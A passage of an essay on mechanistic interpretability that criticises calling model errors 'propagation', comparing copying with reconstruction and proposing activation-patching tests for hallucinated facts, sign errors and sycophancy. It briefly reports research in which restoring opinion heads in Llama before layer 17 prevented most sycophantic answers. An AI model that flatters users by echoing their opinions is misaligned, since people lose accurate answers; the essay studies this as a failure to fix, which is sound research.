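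Talk of information flow can have the same result. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the residual stream a "shared communication channel". This is fair, since every component reads from it and writes to it. However, the word "channel" suggests that the receiver gets the message the sender sent, but a later component may use "Sydney" only as a sign that the answer is an Australian city. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models, combines "hallucination propagation", "information-flow stressors" and "reasoning contamination". The stressors are omitted, contradictory or delayed evidence, so "flow" here refers to the evidence the model is given, not to its layers.

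Jiang and colleagues come closest to a literal epidemic. They write that "errors propagate diffusely" and that an uncorrected parent keeps "spawning new offspring", and they calculate an "Error Node Reproduction Rate". If $V$ is the set of mistakes in a solution, $k(v)$ the number of direct children of mistake $v$, and $L(v)$ its lifespan, measured in levels of the tree, the rate is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{k(v)}{\max(L(v),\,1)}$$

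For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this was 0.047 in the model's first solution to a problem and averaged 0.102 in its later ones. The comparison may be useful, but these numbers differ from a disease's reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases per case and is not divided by a lifespan.

Leaving out the division wouldn't help. Every mistake except a root has exactly one parent, so if there are $N$ mistakes in $F$ trees, the average number of children is

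$$\frac{N-F}{N} = 1 - \frac{F}{N}$$

The average number of further mistakes that each mistake directly causes is below 1 for any finished set of trees, however fast they grew, just as it is for cases in a finished epidemic. With the 5.6 mistakes per tree that Jiang and colleagues found in first solutions on MATH-500, the average is about 0.82. Testing whether mistakes multiply would require checking whether each generation of mistakes is larger than the one before.

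### Where the picture fits

The term "propagation" is popular partly because it fits several facts about transformers. The residual stream keeps what a layer writes until another layer removes it, attention can copy a word from one position to another, and mistakes in the model's output become part of its input when it generates later tokens.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) provides some evidence that attention matters for the spread of false text. It compares Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which update a running summary as they process text. Both families were trained on the same text. The researchers placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, among true ones and asked the models about it. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the matching Mamba did so in 566. For the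 1.4-billion-parameter models, with 31 lines of text, Pythia repeated it 96.4% of the time and Mamba 29.4%.

The larger Mamba could usually repeat a true statement about a fact it couldn't recall on its own, so it could use information from the text. The gap also remained among facts that both models could recall. But Mamba's rate of repeating falsehoods in the longer texts was 50.8%, 70.9%, 29.4% and 76.3%, from the smallest model to the largest. This pattern is irregular, so something besides the absence of attention probably affects the rate too.

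The idea of propagation also suggests that researchers should intervene early, because removing a falsehood near its source should prevent every later copy. This prediction holds in some cases. Restoring a few opinion heads in Llama before layer 17 prevented most sycophantic answers, and correcting a root mistake reduced the growth of Jiang and colleagues' trees.

A second experiment by Sadi and colleagues complicates this advice about early intervention. They took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then made further claims. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but it fell by about as much when they substituted a different wrong fact. If later errors came simply from having a falsehood in the text, the substituted falsehood should have led to as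 many of them as the original did. Perhaps rewriting the rest of the answer was enough to remove some errors, whatever fact it started from.

### Where it misleads

A component that contributes to an error may contain nothing false to extract, even if changing its output fixes the answer. The heads that copy false labels would also copy true ones, and the late layers that write a wrong minus sign also write correct ones. "Propagation" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that falsehood is a substance that enters the model and moves through it.

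"Propagation" also doesn't describe errors caused by missing information. When Sadi and colleagues asked for each of the 111 facts on its own, the models answered correctly for only two. The original mistakes therefore probably occurred because the models lacked the facts, in which case blocking would not have produced the right answers.

*TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, suggests that a model can write a wrong word even when attention brings in correct information and an MLP partly recalls it. The paper gives this as a reason to read the attention and MLP outputs separately. In such a case, following only the wrong word through the layers would miss the information favoring the right one, which also affects the answer.

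"Propagation" also describes self-repair poorly. If researchers remove "Sydney" and a backup head writes it again, the name returns without travelling from the place where they removed it.

An effect can travel through one connection or several, even in similar tasks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows this in two tasks based on small mathematical groups, where the model had to keep updating a stored value. In one, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, but a route of four connections accounted for 68.7%. People tend to imagine propagation along a single path, and someone who expected one might have wrongly concluded from the second task that the information wasn't there.

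Finally, an error doesn't have to multiply within a single forward pass to produce a wrong answer. Attention may copy "Sydney" to many positions, but one wrong contribution at the last token can be enough. Amplifying that contribution doesn't create another error either.

### The trouble with "infodemic"

Misinformation researchers have had a similar argument about the word "infodemic", which became popular in 2020 as a name for the large amount of true and false information about COVID-19. Felix Simon and Chico Camargo objected to it in *Autopsy of a metaphor* (2023). Their later encyclopedia entry, *Infodemic* (2024), gives three reasons: an epidemic has an identifiable cause, while information often has several independent sources; people choose what to believe and share, so information doesn't infect them; and much of it is broadcast to people rather than passed from person to person.

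The point about choice doesn't apply here, since a layer doesn't choose what to believe, but the other two points do. A model may get "Sydney" both from a false passage and from its own training, so there may be no single origin. And when several heads each read the name directly from the same passage, the passage is broadcasting it, as a television report does to its viewers.

Simon and Camargo accept that epidemic models can be useful but add that this isn't evidence that information behaves like a virus. The Skeptic's *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful* defends the comparison more strongly, arguing that such models let researchers estimate reproduction numbers and simulate the effect of measures such as moderation. This is a good reason to use a model if its quantities correspond to something in the system being modeled. To apply one to a transformer, researchers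 would first have to define a case and what it means for one case to cause another.

### Copied or rebuilt?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber offers a better comparison. He argues that people mostly reconstruct ideas when they learn them from others. Communication "is not a xerox machine", he writes in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005). Listeners use what someone says as evidence and combine it with what they already know to build a thought.

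*An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (Sperber, 2000) argues that similar items can be causally linked without being copies of one another. The blog post *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010) quotes Sperber's three conditions for true replication: A must cause B, B must resemble A in the relevant respects, and the process that produces B must get the information that makes them similar from A. In one of his examples, people see a five-pointed star and then draw it from memory. They do this well because they recognise it and draw the star they already know, whereas they reproduce a random scribble badly. The star they saw caused the new drawing and resembles it, but supplied little of its shape.

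The third condition is very close to the content test. If "Sydney" appears in layer 12 and again in layer 25, the first appearance may have caused the second without supplying the name. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) distinguish between behaviour that others copy and behaviour that only triggers something they can already do, as when laughter makes other people laugh. They also point out that a student copying a lecturer's misspelled word may write it correctly, because the student already knows the spelling.

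Sperber's critics don't think reconstruction is always the better description. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) treats this as an empirical question whose answer depends on the subject and on how closely one looks. Storytellers rebuild *Cinderella* around memorable parts such as the pumpkin coach, but parents usually choose an existing name for a baby and leave it unchanged. *Replicate After Reading* (Boudry, 2018) distinguishes between extracting information from a source and evoking information the receiver already has, and applies the distinction at different levels of detail.

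This distinction helps describe the five kinds of error, because a model can copy from the prompt and use information from training at the same time. After "The capital of Poland is London", a model extracts the word "London" from the prompt, but its information about Poland and capitals comes from training. Copying describes well how "London" reaches the answer, but it is a poor description of the off-by-one sums, where the model computes a number that was never in the examples. A user's opinion seems closer to the sums, since opinion heads appear to pass on a reference that later heads use to fetch the answer.

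Misremembered facts have no source in the prompt, so the model must produce the wrong name from what it has learned. The blogger's objection to Sperber also applies here. He had objected that the new star is still a copy, but of the first star the person ever learned. Similarly, "Sydney" may be a copy of something in the training text. That could well be true, but the copying would have happened during training, so patching a finished model can't test it.

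Wrong signs in calculations also look more like reconstruction than propagation, because the late layers mostly write the sign themselves, perhaps from a wrong count that they received. Both accounts are plausible for a written mistake, because the mistake stays in the text unchanged but the next error may be a new calculation based on it.

Scott-Phillips (2017) explains in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive* that what people copy stays stable because the copying is accurate, whereas what they rebuild stays stable because it is easy to rebuild. One could test this in a model by planting an unlikely falsehood, such as that Australia's capital is the small inland city of Wagga Wagga. Accurate copying should preserve this about as well as the more familiar error "Sydney", while reconstruction should often turn it into something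 more familiar. The experiments with mismatched capitals favour copying for simple statements, because models readily repeated even that the capital of Poland is London.

### What each description predicts

These descriptions are useful only if they lead to different experiments. For a model that has answered "Sydney", the table shows where an intervention should help under each description and what should happen when researchers copy in a state from another run.

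| Description | Best place to intervene | What a transplanted state should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The false word's position before a head reads it, or the receiving position afterwards | Make the model answer with whichever city the state contains |
| Selection between candidates | The components that favour one candidate | Bring back "Canberra" even if the state is neutral and only removes support for "Sydney" |
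| Late writing | The last token, in the last layers | Have little effect from a middle layer, unless the state contains a cue |
| Attractor | Several layers or tokens together | Fade if the change is small, and work if it is large enough or repeated |
| Missing truth | Wherever "Canberra" should have entered | Repair the error only if the state supplies "Canberra" |

Copying in a full state from a truthful run just before the output would repair any of these errors, so the useful patches are those made earlier, neutral patches, and patches that contain a different city. More than one description can also fit the same error. For example, a head may copy "Sydney" from a passage, and a later layer may then select it over "Canberra".

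The sign experiments showed that researchers can't tell how easy an error is to change just from knowing that a model writes it late. Agarwal and colleagues also found that reversing the late push worked better on integrals than on determinants in all five models, and late writing doesn't explain the difference.

"Attractor" is the hardest of these descriptions to test because almost any stable error seems to fit it, including one that persists only because the prompt usually produces it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) warns that a state's path through the layers "under-determines the computation", so different computations could produce the same path. Sperber also uses "attractor", for forms towards which people's reconstructions tend to drift, but according to Acerbi and Mesoudi, he regards naming one only as a way "to suggest the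 kind of causal explanations to be sought".

### Is a loose word harmless?

One can defend "propagation" as shorthand. If researchers write that an error propagates from layer 12 to layer 25, and explain that blocking the connection between those layers removes "Sydney" from the answer, readers know what the researchers did and can repeat the experiment while ignoring the metaphor. Most of the papers discussed here describe their interventions, so the word alone is no reason to reject their results.

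This defence works for the claims that researchers test, but the metaphor also affects which claims they think of testing. Someone who expects a falsehood to travel will look for its source and path, and may not check whether the model encoded the right answer or whether several heads independently supplied the wrong one. Simon and Camargo similarly say that strong metaphors create mental models of the things they describe.

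In *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Camargo and Simon (2021) advise against looking for a better metaphor to replace "infodemic". They recommend existing terms that are already reasonably precise, such as "false information" and "propaganda". Interpretability researchers also have such terms, and can write that a head copies the wrong city, that a late MLP raises that city's logit, or that the model fails to retrieve the right city. Each description identifies what to patch.
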